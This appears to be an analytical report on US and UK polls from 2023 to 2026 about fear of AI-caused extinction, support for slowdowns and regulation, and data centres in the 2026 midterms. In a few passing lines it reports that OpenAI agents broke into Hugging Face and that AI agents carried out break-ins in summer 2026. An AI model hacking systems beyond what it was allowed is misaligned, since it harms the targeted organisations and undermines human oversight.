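Naming a threat seems to create some concern about it. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. That rose to 46% when the cause was AI and 66% when it was nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, since anybody who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that the human race will end. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A more charitable explanation is that many respondents hadn't thought of nuclear war until YouGov asked about it.

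Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 American citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. That category includes both AI and nuclear weapons, so concern about it should be at least as high as concern about AI alone. But Quinnipiac's figure for AI seven months later was 32 points higher.

The two surveys differed in at least four ways. YouGov did not name AI in the question, and the rest of its survey dealt with everyday matters such as smartphones, sleep and attention span. It asked whether a technology "will cause" the end of humanity, whereas Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" it. About 14% of YouGov's respondents took neither side, against 2% of Quinnipiac's, so more people may have felt obliged to choose in the later poll. Finally, the later poll followed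 a summer of alarming news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The two totals do not show how much each difference contributed, so the gap between them does not measure how much fear grew in seven months.

People also express more concern about threats when they can rate each one separately than when they must choose among them. When YouGov had respondents rate nine possible causes of extinction separately in 2023, 53% were at least somewhat concerned about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. One in ten were concerned about all nine, including alien invasion. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey of 1,128 citizens, limited respondents to three likely causes of human extinction.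 Nuclear war still led with 55%, but 34% chose climate change and 26% a pandemic. The limit does not explain the whole drop, because the surveys were two years apart and the first asked about concern while the second asked about likelihood.

Smaller changes have surprisingly little effect. YouGov's first poll, of 20,810 adults in early April 2023, drew complaints that it had primed people to worry. Before asking about extinction, YouGov had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, followed by a question quoting a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov responded with the poll of 1,000 citizens described above. It removed the first question, moved the second after the one on extinction, asked about eight other threats alongside AI, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned.

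A test of longer descriptions had a similar outcome. Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, reports on a study of 403 people in the United States that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated 16 possible concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). About half read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read several paragraphs with vivid examples. The longer text raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. However, the short definitions already mentioned the harm, so the study shows only that extra detail adds little once people know what the harm is.

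In the same study, people who worried more about one of the concerns tended to worry more about the others. The average correlation was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. So the extinction polls probably measure, in part, a general unease about AI that would show up in answers to almost any question on the subject.

In ABC's poll, more respondents saw a high risk of human extinction from AI (33%) than a big chance that it would make people more productive (20%), and 38% saw little or no chance that it would. In the usual takeover argument, AI is dangerous because it is so capable. Some people may believe that AI will be powerful and still make workers lazier, but others may be giving AI bad marks on whatever the pollster asks about.

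### Misuse worries more people than AI acting alone

When asked to choose, more Americans say they are worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about misuse by people and 33% about autonomous agents, while 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity and 12% had no opinion.

A third is still a large share for the stranger of the two ideas, and the question doesn't show how many people fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September poll with YouGov, reports the two worries separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to do harm. Misuse was also the more common worry in Quinnipiac's poll, but many of those who put it first must be worried about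 autonomous AI as well. Neither result shows that the public has dismissed the idea of a takeover.

Hacking came out on top in the ABC poll. The Pulse of NH gives these shares of Americans who saw a high risk of each outcome:

| Possible result of the growth of AI | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
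| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The 73% figure does not measure fear of misuse alone, because the phrase "AI hacking secure computer systems" does not specify who starts the attack. It covers both a criminal gang using a good model and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The hacking also need not be catastrophic, since stealing a customer list would count. The result shows that most Americans think AI is dangerous to computer security, but not that they expect attacks on power grids or hospitals.

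Quinnipiac also found that 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, and Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% worried that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The matching figures are easy to confuse, but the match is a coincidence. "Serious harm" can mean anything from job losses to extinction.

Fear of hostile governments using AI was widespread before the events of 2026. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. Nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. The word "attack" is also broad here, so a respondent thinking of fake social media accounts could give the same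 answer as one thinking of a national blackout.

The Clearer Thinking study offers the longest list of alternatives. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, the use of AI for authoritarian control, job losses, concentration of power, autonomous weapons and, in seventh place, gradually handing control to AI. Superintelligence was only thirteenth, behind plagiarism and students passing off AI's work as their own. Low-quality AI content, relationships with AI and the suffering of AI systems were at the bottom.

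The top three are all things that people do with AI. Travis M. is confident that they worry participants more than the bottom twelve, but many of the scores further down were too close together to rank reliably. Superintelligence ranked low but still scored above 2, the point labelled "somewhat concerned", as did every other item except AI suffering. The participants came from an online recruitment service, and three quarters claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, so the ranking is a better guide to the order of people's worries than to how worried the whole country is.

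A slow loss of human control ranks above sudden disaster in both ABC's list and Clearer Thinking's. ABC found that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to decide things without AI, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk more than an overnight takeover, but only loosely, because a person could lose the ability to plan a holiday without a chatbot while humanity kept control over its future.

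Americans also worry more about AI's effects on society than on themselves. Among Clearer Thinking's participants, 55% expressed high concern about its effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. About 43% were more concerned for society, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. ABC found a smaller gap, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 49% calling it bad for them personally. This pattern suggests that many people think of AI's dangers as something that happens to the country at large, even though extinction would harm everyone personally.

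### Who is more afraid

How far the parties differ depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. But The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) shows that 17% of each group thought it almost certain. Most of the gap came from the next-highest answer, a significant risk, chosen by 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters.

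Other polls that autumn found a wider split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, a gap that did not exist in 2023. ABC found that 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The parties were further apart on AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But majorities of every party told ABC that the risk of hacking was high. Cyberattacks are familiar, and voters don't need to trust an AI company or a politician to believe that one could happen.

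In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. The age gap was about as wide for asteroids and alien invasion, so it was not specific to AI, but the age groups did not differ on nuclear weapons or world war. People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were also more concerned than those who never did, by 63% to 37%. Using AI may not be the reason, since the poll cannot separate its effect from that of being young.

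The smaller Clearer Thinking study found no link between age and concern in 2025. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned, but all personal characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences between participants. Conservatives were somewhat less worried about inequality and discrimination, but being conservative did not predict overall concern. The study took place a year before the autumn 2026 polls, and with a sample of 403 it could have missed a modest difference.

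### The public and the experts

Differences in wording also make it hard to compare the public with experts. Roughly 40% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 37% of Americans told Public First that the risk was significant or almost certain. The percentages are similar, but "more than 10%" is far from "almost certain", and some of the researchers were thinking of outcomes short of destruction.

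Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, The Straits Times reported. The estimate made news because it was so alarming, but it would probably count as a moderate or significant risk in the Politico poll. If so, the one American in six who chose the poll's strongest answer was more pessimistic than Hubinger.

Working in technology does not seem to make people much less worried. In the survey from early 2026, YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned that a technology would end the human race, about the same as the 41% of all respondents. More of them said they were not concerned (51%, against 45% of all respondents), because fewer were unsure. However, most of these people have probably never built an AI model. In the Clearer Thinking study, how much participants said they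 knew about AI was unrelated to how much they worried. Only ten of them called themselves experts, too few to show whether specialists differ from everyone else.

Experts and the public seem closer on which dangers matter most. In a Delphi study of 272 experts, who gave their judgements over several rounds and saw one another's answers in between, weapons and cyberattacks led the top concerns with 26.8%. Both are ways people could misuse AI, and the public also tends to put misuse first.

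The public and experts differ more on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the predictions of experts, skilled forecasters and ordinary people, finds that the public expects slower progress than experts do. Many people apparently fear AI without expecting it to improve especially fast, which suggests that their fear of extinction doesn't depend on the argument about an intelligence explosion. They may have in mind misuse, a distant future, or no particular sequence of events.

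### Outside the United States

On 10 September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether human extinction caused by AI was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question is stricter than Politico's or Quinnipiac's because it covers only total extinction, but looser because a prospect can be realistic without being likely. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might choose either answer. The question therefore belongs with neither the concern questions nor the likelihood questions, and its results cannot be compared directly with the American percentages.

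That month, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also described growing worry after a week of warnings about the technology. Worry about AI's impact is much broader than fear of extinction and could rise because of jobs alone. But its growth in Britain suggests that the unease in autumn 2026 was not only a reaction to American party politics.

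## Polls over time: what changed from 2023 to 2026

Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI capture a single moment, so they can't show whether opinion has changed. The best exception on extinction is a question YouGov has asked Americans repeatedly since April 2023, about how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

The first two readings below come from YouGov's April 2023 polls, and the third comes from a one-day poll that YouGov (2023) ran that November. The two 2025 readings come from YouGov (2025), and the spring 2026 reading comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

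| When | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% |

Concern about extinction was about the same in the spring of 2026 as it had been three years earlier, and the share who were very concerned went from 19% to 18%. Warnings and rapidly improving models had not raised overall concern in that time, though it might have fallen without them.

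### Telling change from chance

The dip to 37% needs checking, because two polls will differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind. The usual margin of error applies to one figure. A change involves two figures, both subject to chance, so its margin is larger:

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who gave the answer in each poll, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people asked. If opinion has stayed the same, the difference will exceed this margin only about one time in twenty. Pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, and this adds to the error. For the April 2026 poll, the standard formula for a single figure gives a margin of 3.0 points, while YouGov published a margin of 3.8.

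Concern rose by 6 points between March and June 2025. If the March sample was about as large as the June one, the margin of error for that change is 4.1 points, or 5.2 with the same allowance for weighting, so the rise was probably real. The preceding fall from 43% to 37% is also larger than its margin of error. But March 2025 is the lowest of the six readings, and an unusually low reading is often partly due to chance, so chance may also explain some of the rise that followed.

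The 3-point drop during 2023 is borderline, with a margin of error of 2.3 points before weighting and 2.9 after. Nearly all of that error comes from the November sample, which was much smaller than the April one. The 2-point rise from June 2025 to April 2026 is well within the margin of error.

These calculations account only for sampling error. YouGov kept the question's wording but changed what came before it. In the 2026 survey, the question followed a long series of others on subjects such as deepfakes, surveillance, conscious machines and the military's use of deadly force. Those earlier questions might have made respondents gloomier, although question order had made no visible difference in April 2023.

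The other answers did change between November 2023 and April 2026. The share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% to 38%, while the share who were unsure rose from 11% to 18%. Some of this change could come from differences between a quick one-day poll and a long survey. If the change is real, fewer Americans now dismiss the idea of extinction by AI, but most of those who stopped dismissing it did not become concerned.

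### The same total, different people

In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. By April 2026 this gap had disappeared, because concern had fallen to 43% in the younger group and risen to 44% in the older one. The 2026 poll included only 283 people under 30 and 209 aged 65 or over, and the 2023 groups cannot have been much larger, but changes of 17 and 14 points are more than chance would normally produce in groups of a few hundred.

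A political gap in concern about extinction opened as the age gap closed. YouGov found that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise alone would add about 5 points to the national total.

It is harder to tell when the gap opened. In April 2026, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The 4-point difference between the two parties was too small to distinguish from chance, which can easily produce a gap of 8 or 9 points in groups of that size. Much of the split may therefore have appeared between April and September. But party is not the same as ideology. Many Democrats call themselves moderates, so liberals may already have been well above the Democratic average in April.

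One possible explanation is that Americans take cues from politicians. Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and liberals who distrust him may have taken the warnings more seriously. Conservatives heard conflicting messages, because Trump's ally Steve Bannon was among those calling for federal action, according to The Straits Times. Other explanations also fit the pattern, such as growing hostility on the left towards technology companies. Some people may also have changed their political label over the three years, which could shift each group's poll results even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

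The split is clearer in some polls than in others. CBS News reported in mid-September 2026 that views on AI did not closely follow age or partisanship. Expecting job losses was a better predictor of pessimism.

### General attitudes towards AI

Most repeated questions about AI do not mention extinction. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each year:

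| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as chatbots were becoming familiar. The total has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. But from 2023 to 2026, the figure rose 13 points among people under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

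Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55% in Pew's surveys, while the share concerned about extinction fell from 60% to 43% in YouGov's. The two organisations recruit their samples differently, so their figures should not be compared point by point, but that difference is unlikely to explain opposite trends of this size. Jobs are a more likely reason, as the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Growing unease about AI among young adults is therefore poor evidence that more of them expect a takeover.

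Other general questions show a dip followed by a recovery, much like the extinction series. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that, in surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share therefore rose sharply in the last year but is almost unchanged since 2023. Young adults are again the exception, as the share among 18- to 29-year-olds rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, with most of the increase in the last year.

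In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so part of the change may have come from people making up their minds. Quinnipiac's figure is higher than Gallup's largely because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, an answer 52% chose in 2026.

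In YouGov polls, the share of respondents who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. The rise ended a year before the alarming news of summer 2026.

The longest of these series comes from Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research. It asks people to choose between two statements, one that AI has tremendous potential to improve life and one that it presents significant risks. *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* reports that the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, while the share choosing the potential fell from about 52% to 43%. The risks statement gives job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse as examples, so this trend too has little to do with sudden catastrophe.

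At least one measure of opinion about AI showed no clear worsening during 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers two surveys, one of 1,330 people in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years was 41.9% in the first survey and 39.5% in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 percentage points to a rise of 2.4, so the share may not have changed.

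Annenberg surveyed 1,241 of the same people both times, and comparing each person's two answers removes the chance differences that come from reaching different people. This comparison found no detectable change in views of AI's overall effect on the country. The share fell by 1.4 points, with an interval from a 5.1-point fall to a 2.3-point rise. The method is sensitive enough to detect a large change. Over the same four months in the first half of 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and by 12.5 points among those who took both surveys.

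### Before and after the summer of 2026

Several of these polls finished too early to measure a reaction to the events of July to September 2026. Pew finished interviewing on 28 June and Annenberg on 19 July. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* had reported the Bentley-Gallup results by the end of July. These polls can serve as a baseline for later surveys.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% when Reuters and Ipsos asked the same question in August. The Straits Times reported that this was the highest share since the pollsters first asked the question in March.

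A 3-point change is too small to rule out chance at that sample size. If the August poll was equally large, the margin of error for the change is 3.8 points before accounting for weighting. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll's published margin of error as 3 points. If both polls had that margin, the margin for the change would be about 4.2 points (3 multiplied by the square root of 2). Even without weighting, two polls of this size would differ by at least 3 points about 12% of the time if opinion had not changed. Each poll would need around 2,000 people for a 3-point change to exceed the margin, and more once weighting is included.

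Rounding adds uncertainty, because the difference between figures rounded to 36% and 39% could be from 2 to 4 points. The record high is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If Reuters and Ipsos asked the question every month from March to September, the seventh reading would be the highest about one time in seven even if opinion never changed.

The same figures are also compatible with a real rise of 6 points, and other polls also suggest an increase. YouGov concluded from its poll for *The Economist* of 18–21 September that concerns about AI were "rising quickly". In that poll, 45% of independents called AI's risks very serious, which put them closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The jump among liberals on extinction is far too large to be chance, although it could have begun well before the summer. Concern probably did rise, mostly on the left, but the overall increase in negative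 views was probably small.

August is also a poor baseline. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so the August figure would already have included people alarmed by that news. Comparing August with September mainly captures reactions to later events, such as an Anthropic researcher's resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown. The September polls also took place at the height of the coverage, and the reaction they measured that week may not have lasted.

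Even if a rise were large and certain, its cause would be unclear. The whole country was exposed to the same news, so there is no comparable group that missed it. During the same weeks, candidates were campaigning for the November midterms, and people were arguing about data centres and jobs. Some measures had also been getting worse since early 2025, so part of any later rise might have happened without the break-ins or the warnings. Comparing people who had followed the calls for a slowdown with those who hadn't would not solve the problem, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it.

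A survey already under way when news breaks offers a better test, because people interviewed the day before and the day after differ little except in whether they could have heard the news. Annenberg's summer survey came close to this design. Annenberg interviewed 652 people between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July, and weighted each half to represent the country. But each half had a margin of error of about 5 points, so an event between the two would have had to shift opinion by about 7 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

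## Whether worry becomes a priority, a policy demand or a vote

Few American voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a leading political issue. The online magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain, who directs its political data, reports that 27% called extinction by AI likely, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents called extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

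Those three figures are enough to work out the rest of this table:

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction by AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Don't think so, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who think extinction is likely put AI in their top two (2 divided by 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 divided by 73). The published figures are rounded, so the first share could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even so, expecting AI to end humanity seems to make little difference to whether a voter treats AI as a priority. Most of those who ranked AI highly probably had some other reason, such as jobs.

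### Why so few rank it highly

Part of the gap comes from the format of the question. A voter who may name only two issues will often use one of them on prices. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 46% of voters chose the cost of living as their first or second issue and 4% chose AI. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports a survey that let registered voters rate each issue separately. There, 44% called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh out of 16 issues. The two surveys worded some of the issues slightly differently, but a comparison is still useful:

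| Issue | Very important to vote (Pew, October) | First or second issue (Puck, June) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 68% | 13% |
| Education | 62% | 2% |
| Immigration | 59% | 14% |
| Abortion | 46% | 2% |
| Guns | 45% | 2% |
| AI | 44% | 4% |
| Environment and climate | 41% | 6% |

Education falls even further than AI in a forced choice, yet few people would conclude that Americans don't care about schools. A low rank in this format is therefore normal for all but a few issues. But the format cannot explain why voters who expect extinction rank AI hardly any higher than other voters do.

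Many of the 27% may not hold the belief firmly. People can pick "likely" in a survey without having drawn any conclusions from it, and if many did, one would expect the near-identical shares in the first table. Similarly, 55% of Americans in YouGov's 2025 survey named nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction, yet only 8% of Puck's respondents put national security among their top two issues. Asking the same voters again some months later, or asking them for a probability and a date, would be a good test of how firmly they hold the belief.

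The survey may also have prompted the answer by raising the subject. This effect looks small, since naming AI raised concern about the end of the human race by only 3 points in YouGov's 2023 poll. But that comparison measured concern, and voters with no settled view might be more easily influenced when asked how likely that outcome is.

Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, favour a third explanation, that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters in their poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. This fits their explanation, although voters might protect manufacturing anyway because it has long had a special place in American politics. Jain also compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional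 right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it. Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a priority in the same way, through a crisis.

If distance is the main reason, the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 should have moved AI up the list. These surveys cannot show whether AI moved up, because *The Argument* and Puck asked their questions before that summer and Pew's October figure comes from a different kind of question.

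People might also believe in the danger but think their vote can do nothing about it. A survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, conducted in late September, found that 61% thought people would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if companies built it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) took such fears as a sign that AI could sway the election. But people who expect to lose control of such an AI once it is built may still think they have a say in whether it is built. Voters' views of the parties are more relevant evidence. Roughly half of those who voted for Democratic House candidates in November thought neither party could handle AI better than the other, according to CNN's summary in Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory*, though the summary could also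 mean they thought neither could handle it well. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on an issue has little reason to base their vote on it, however serious it is.

Of these explanations, distance and weak belief have the most support. They are hard to tell apart because people rarely think carefully about a danger that seems remote. Powerlessness is plausible, but none of these surveys included a direct question about it.

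### Stopping, slowing down and regulating

Americans are much more united on what they want done about AI than on how much it matters to them. Four polls from September 2026 offered them different choices:

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What AI companies in the United States should do, with four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
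| Politico/Public First | Pausing or continuing AI development | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether a slowdown would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |

CBS News got a similar result in its own September poll, which it summarized as the public wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

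Support for a halt depends on what other options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, nearly half of respondents chose a pause over continuing. When Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, only 30% wanted to stop, probably because many people want more caution and will accept a pause if they can't choose a slowdown. Neither figure measures how many Americans support the indefinite bans that some campaigners want. Quinnipiac's strictest option lasts only until somebody can evaluate the systems' safety, which a respondent may imagine taking a few weeks.

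"Slow down" is just as vague. It could mean a month's delay before each new model or a treaty that holds back progress for a decade, and the 47% may not agree on which. Opposition to superintelligent AI is also narrower than opposition to AI. Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, so a person could oppose it and still want better medical software. About a third of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll called a slowdown neither good nor bad, which is a large group to have no clear view when the companies' own calls for a slowdown were in the news.

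Regulating AI is more popular than any change in the pace of its development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. The vagueness of the word "guardrails" helps to explain such a high figure. On the more specific question of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 86% were in favour and 9% against. Because respondents agreed despite the possible slowdown, this is probably the best evidence that the public wants binding rules. It doesn't show that they want the rules because they fear extinction, since independent standards would appeal equally to someone worried about scams or faulty medical advice.

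### China and the race

Opponents of a slowdown usually argue that it would let China overtake the United States, but mentioning competition doesn't seem to reverse the public's preference. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to weigh safety against staying ahead, 73% put safety first, while 55% called a slowdown good in the same poll. If the thought of losing the race made people less cautious, one would expect the first figure to be the lower of the two.

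However, the two questions are too different for the 18 points to measure an effect. Asking people to choose between two priorities gives them less room to express no view. Respondents can also put safety first without giving anything up, because they may believe that the country can be both safe and ahead. It would be a much harder test if respondents were told that an American pause would give China a one-year lead in military AI. Pollsters could measure the effect by asking half their sample about a pause alone and the other half about a pause that China does not join.

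Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy interprets the poll's results as showing that voters value safety above innovation. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), he says about seven in ten people would rather vote for a candidate who wants guardrails and a somewhat slower pace than for one who wants to press ahead. This measures whether people prefer caution to speed in a candidate, but not whether they would still prefer caution if a rival country were moving fast.

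### Trust in the companies

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in them, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants* describes a survey of 37 closely contested congressional districts by the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that analyses elections. Voters there viewed AI companies unfavourably by two to one.

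In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, so at least 47% held both views (74 plus 73 minus 100). Some critics suspect that the leaders talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful, but the overlap shows that fear isn't limited to people who trust them. Some of those who hold both views may have become afraid for reasons other than the leaders' warnings. Some may distrust the leaders but still believe a warning that seems to go against the leaders' own interests. Others may fear AI because they distrust the people building it.

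Distrust of AI companies also helps explain why outside standards are so popular. People who doubt a company will put little faith in its voluntary promise to slow down. But they do not necessarily trust the government either, and a poll question that says "independent" lets respondents imagine an inspector they would trust.

### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. In the poll of voters that CNN published, 23% said AI data centres were crucial to their vote. These centres house the computers on which companies train and run AI models.

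Edwards-Levy (2025) explained the method in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, when CNN used it for state elections a year earlier. The polling firm SSRS combines thousands of interviews from before the election with others at polling places, and later adjusts the results to match the actual vote. Montanaro, Conley and Jin add in *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* that SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations in 2026, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. CNN and CBS therefore reported on the same voters, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

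Commentators interpreted the results differently. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) said a majority of voters considered data centres a top issue. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) attributed the Republican defeat to the war in Iran, the cost of living, immigration enforcement and corruption, and did not include AI among the causes.

*Reason*'s majority appears only when voters who called the issue "major" are added to those who called it "crucial". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Other subjects did far better by the same measure:

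| Issue | Major factor or more, all voters | Crucial, Democratic House voters |
|---|---|---|
| Government corruption | about 90% | 62% |
| Cost of living | about 90% | 59% |
| War with Iran | 74% | – |
| AI data centres | over 50% | under 30% |
| Immigration enforcement | – | 28% |

The first two figures for all voters come from CBS News (2026), and the second column comes from CNN's analysis in Scripps News. The Iran figure is less reliable because Hot Air took it from a social media post. Data centres were not the main reason for most people's votes. Still, they mattered to Democratic House voters about as much as immigration enforcement did, even though few people had heard of the issue a few years earlier. Immigration enforcement was crucial to nearly half of Republican House voters.

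The survey also asked voters to pick the country's most important issue, but AI was not among the options, which were the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration.

### Fear of AI or fear of the building next door

The 23% figure is very weak evidence of fear of catastrophe, because the question measured how much AI data centres mattered to voters but not which side they were on. A voter could call them crucial because they want to stop a takeover, because their electricity bill has gone up, or because they work in construction and want the jobs.

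Surveys that ask people why they oppose data centres suggest that local reasons are more common than concerns about AI itself. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers describe an August poll of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which was the closest any quoted answer came to the subject of catastrophic risk. In PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, local critics likewise complained about noise, property values, energy and water.

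Opinions about data centres and AI are nevertheless connected. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. But the harm these voters expected was not necessarily catastrophic, and many people oppose data centres without expecting AI to be mostly harmful. Among Democratic House voters, 88% would oppose a local data centre and 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society, so at least 23% would oppose the data centre without holding that view of AI.

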